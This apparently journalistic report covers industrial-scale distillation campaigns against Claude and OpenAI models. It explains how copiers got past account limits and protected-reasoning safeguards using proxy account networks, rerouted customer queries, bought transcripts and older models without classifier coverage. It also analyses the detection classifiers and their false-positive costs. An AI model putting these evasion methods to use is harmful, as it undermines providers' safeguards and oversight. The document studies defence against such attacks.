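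These four figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. The real growth is uncertain, because Anthropic may have become better at finding campaigns and did not say how long the earlier ones lasted. But the detection tools and account checks it announced in February did not end the copying.

According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic could attribute the accounts in Alibaba's campaign to a single operation because they all used the same fixed prompt.

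Other campaigns were harder to distinguish from normal use because real customers had written the queries. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. A detector trained to flag unusual queries would have little evidence for flagging these requests.

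According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. Even if a provider bans the account that collected such transcripts, it can't recall any already sold.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract protected reasoning, the working that the company hides from customers. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious requests, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI linked related activity to a group of more than 15,000 users and had shut it down by 28 July.

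OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company offered no hard evidence for this. OpenAI also didn't disclose how many attempts succeeded.

### Why a limit on each account would do little

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. The table compares this with the later campaigns whose exchange and account numbers are both public. The averages for Alibaba and for the campaign against OpenAI are upper limits, because the companies gave only a minimum number of accounts.

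| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, May–July | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 | 470 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, two days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 2 |

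A limit of 1,000 queries per account per day would not have affected the average account in any of these campaigns, though some accounts were heavier users than average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges in the February count, an average of at least 3,400 per account.

If Anthropic had limited each account to 67 exchanges in total, a tenth of the February average, the 24,000 accounts could still have collected 1.6 million answers. Anthropic would have had to allow less than one exchange per account to keep them to 10,000 answers, the number Zhang and colleagues used to improve a small student model.

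Ordinary customers would reach such a limit quickly. A coding assistant sends a new request for each step of a task, such as reading a file or running a test. If a typical task took 50 requests, a programmer with a lifetime limit of 67 would run out during the second task.

A daily limit would be a greater obstacle to a campaign like Alibaba's, which used few accounts heavily. At 100 exchanges per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 16,400 accounts instead of 3,500 to keep up its average rate. But a single proxy network had already run more than 20,000 accounts by February.

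Some useful distillation is too small for any practical limit to catch. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper model and made 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. They could reuse those examples without sending another query.

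### What Anthropic changed by October

In August 2026, independent researchers showed that outsiders could recover the protected reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have since focused on protecting this reasoning.

Anthropic described its new safeguards on 12 October, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* covers them in detail. Customers can now reuse a reasoning trace in fewer places. For example, only the organisation that made the original request can use a trace from Claude Sonnet 5.5. API accounts opened since 31 August can no longer edit certain parts of an earlier conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

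Anthropic also trained two classifiers to recognise requests for the full reasoning. Internal and external testers tried to get past them, and Anthropic then fixed the weaknesses the testers found.

Anthropic combines evidence from different accounts, including similar wording, payment methods and timing, to find proxy networks sooner. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. Even fast bans can come too late, because at Alibaba's peak rate of almost 3 million exchanges a day, a campaign could complete about 250,000 exchanges in two hours. Anthropic can use classifiers to withhold the reasoning before it has identified the network.

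Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block before the model answers, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. It applies the charge only where it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1%.

Anthropic reported that distillers were extracting 90–99% fewer reasoning tokens after it introduced new safeguards, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic put the false-positive rate below 0.1% and called the system roughly as robust as the one that prevents Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

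Anthropic made these measurements itself, and they count reasoning tokens taken from its platform rather than what rivals' models learned. They miss any extraction Anthropic failed to notice, and distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system. It also doesn't know how long the safeguards will hold, according to the French technology site Clubic.

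A 90–99% reduction would still leave Alibaba with between 1.5 million and 15 million of its 151 million exchanges, and the upper figure exceeds MiniMax's 13 million. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, gains were already slowing at 15,000 queries, so a 90% cut in data could reduce learning by less than 90%. However, a large commercial model may benefit from far more data than their small student did.

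The count also leaves out final answers and summaries, which Javaheri and colleagues used to rebuild reasoning that was sometimes as useful for training as the original.

Older models may be a bigger gap. The classifiers cover Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, found its defences too difficult and moved to Opus 4.6, which the classifiers don't cover. Fable's better safeguards protected it in this case, but Zhipu could continue with a weaker model. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to extend the classifiers to older models or withdraw those models.

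In OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. If those rates apply to each attempt, collecting 10,000 traces would take about 5 million attempts instead of 18,500, and a provider would be much more likely to notice. This was also an internal test, and real attackers may find methods that the automated ones didn't try.

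### Has any of this slowed the rivals?

The public evidence that blocking distillation has delayed a rival's model comes mainly from an anonymous source. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Zhipu had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and expected new US restrictions on computing power to delay the model further.

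Zhipu still released another model, GLM-5.4, that week. It has 750 billion weights, and the company claims that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, better engineering can make up for at least some of what a developer loses when distillation becomes harder.

Sources disagree about how much the copied data contributed. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work described distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

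The accused companies have said little in public. According to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Moonshot denied that distillation explained the gains in its Kimi K3 model and attributed them to architecture changes. However, a developer can change the architecture and also use distillation. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's October accusations or the delay to GLM-5.5.

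Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told Lin that restrictions on distillation would affect some Chinese developers sooner than restrictions on computing power. Developers use other models' answers mainly in post-training, which refines a finished base model for particular tasks, so they can use those answers to improve an existing model between major releases. Building a new base model depends more on computing power.

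The distillation experiments are consistent with Chan's distinction, since distillation improved small student models that already had general knowledge. The experiments don't show how much Moonshot or Alibaba gained, because those companies have far larger models, more data and more money for further training. Measuring that gain directly would require training the same large model with and without the copied answers, and no company has published such a comparison.

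In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before adopting new restrictions. The question also matters to providers, because the restrictions are expensive whether or not they slow rivals.

### What honest customers pay

As in membership inference, even a false-positive rate below 0.1% can produce many false alarms when the cases being sought are rare. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attempts to extract reasoning, and a filter catches 99% of those attempts. It would block 990 extraction attempts and, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 999 honest requests, so about half of its blocks would be mistakes.

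Some of those customers now also pay for the requests that Anthropic refuses. One refused request may cost little, but a company that has built a product on Claude can't easily explain to its users why an ordinary question failed. Several developers who weren't copying anything had to rewrite software that edited earlier parts of a conversation.

In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The stricter checks affect students, independent researchers and new companies, who are also the customers least likely to have an established business record. OpenAI strengthened its sign-up controls after the July campaign.

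Regional restrictions exclude every commercial customer in China, whatever their purpose, but do less to exclude a determined developer. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic could reject more accounts from those countries, but many would belong to genuine local customers.

Customers also lose some privacy, because a provider has to compare queries, payments and connection records across its customers to find coordinated accounts. Anthropic's September findings show that it could see working passwords for a Russian government database and a question, from someone it believed was linked to China's army, about a person tracked on hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The people who sent this information to Chinese services did not know it would reach Anthropic.

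Anthropic's direct cost is lost sales, since the fraudulent accounts were paying customers. The company claims to have given up trillions of tokens of paid use. Exame cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, so each trillion tokens would be worth $50 million if they were all Fable output. The actual loss per trillion was probably lower, because older models and input tokens usually cost less.

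### What researchers and auditors lose

Outside researchers often need the same information as someone copying a model. Google once showed users Gemini's reasoning traces, and prominent early research on reasoning relied on them. Google later hid the traces, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation was probably the reason.

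An auditor's queries can also look like an attack. Someone checking how much of a book a model has memorised needs far more samples when the API withholds token probabilities, and providers try to block that kind of repetitive, high-volume traffic. Spreading the queries over many accounts to avoid being blocked would break the rules that honest researchers are supposed to follow.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than the public API. With the weights, auditors can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internals and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to get information on how the developer built and tested the model, because queries alone may not reveal why it fails.

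Every additional person with access could leak the model, but Casper and colleagues argue that technical, physical and legal safeguards can reduce this risk. A developer could let auditors run calculations on its own computers without copying the weights, or have them work on its premises under contract. Auditors can then have white-box access even while the public API becomes more restrictive.

That solution works for auditors approved by the developer or a regulator, but it does less for university researchers without such an arrangement, or for critics the developer would rather not invite. Independent researchers found the weakness in protected reasoning and reported it to the companies, which then fixed it. If researchers have to pay for blocked requests and risk losing their accounts, fewer may look for other weaknesses.

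Providers could reduce these burdens by exempting registered researchers from some limits. But distillers have already abused security research programmes, among other routes, so the exemption would need its own strict checks.

### Cooperation and government action

Better protection at one company may simply send distillers to another. Protection also has to cover the cloud companies and resellers that sell access to the same model. OpenAI next plans to give partner-hosted versions of its models the same protections as its own service.

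Providers have begun to share information about copying campaigns. In February, Anthropic was sending technical indicators to other developers, cloud companies and authorities. OpenAI shared its findings from July through government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A payment method or proxy network identified by one company can help another find the same operation sooner. However, with shared records, a customer wrongly flagged by one provider could lose access to several.

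The US government has supported the companies mainly with warnings. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models, according to ASIS International, a security association. In September, the FBI and two other US agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies advised providers to improve detection, share intelligence and alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. As in the research tests, altered answers would harm honest customers whom the provider wrongly suspects.

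China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, saying they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common, neutral technique. Distillation itself isn't illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. Critics also object that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

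In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of stronger penalties, saying that covert, large-scale distillation could lead to sanctions or placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not listed any company for distillation by mid-October.

The US restricted computing power instead. Since 19 November, some overseas data centres have needed a licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. This rule limits what a developer can train, whether or not the developer uses copied answers, so its effects will be hard to separate from those of the model providers' own safeguards.

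Chinese officials told American officials in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator to clarify when ordinary use of a foreign model becomes organised collection of training data, according to a person familiar with the discussions.
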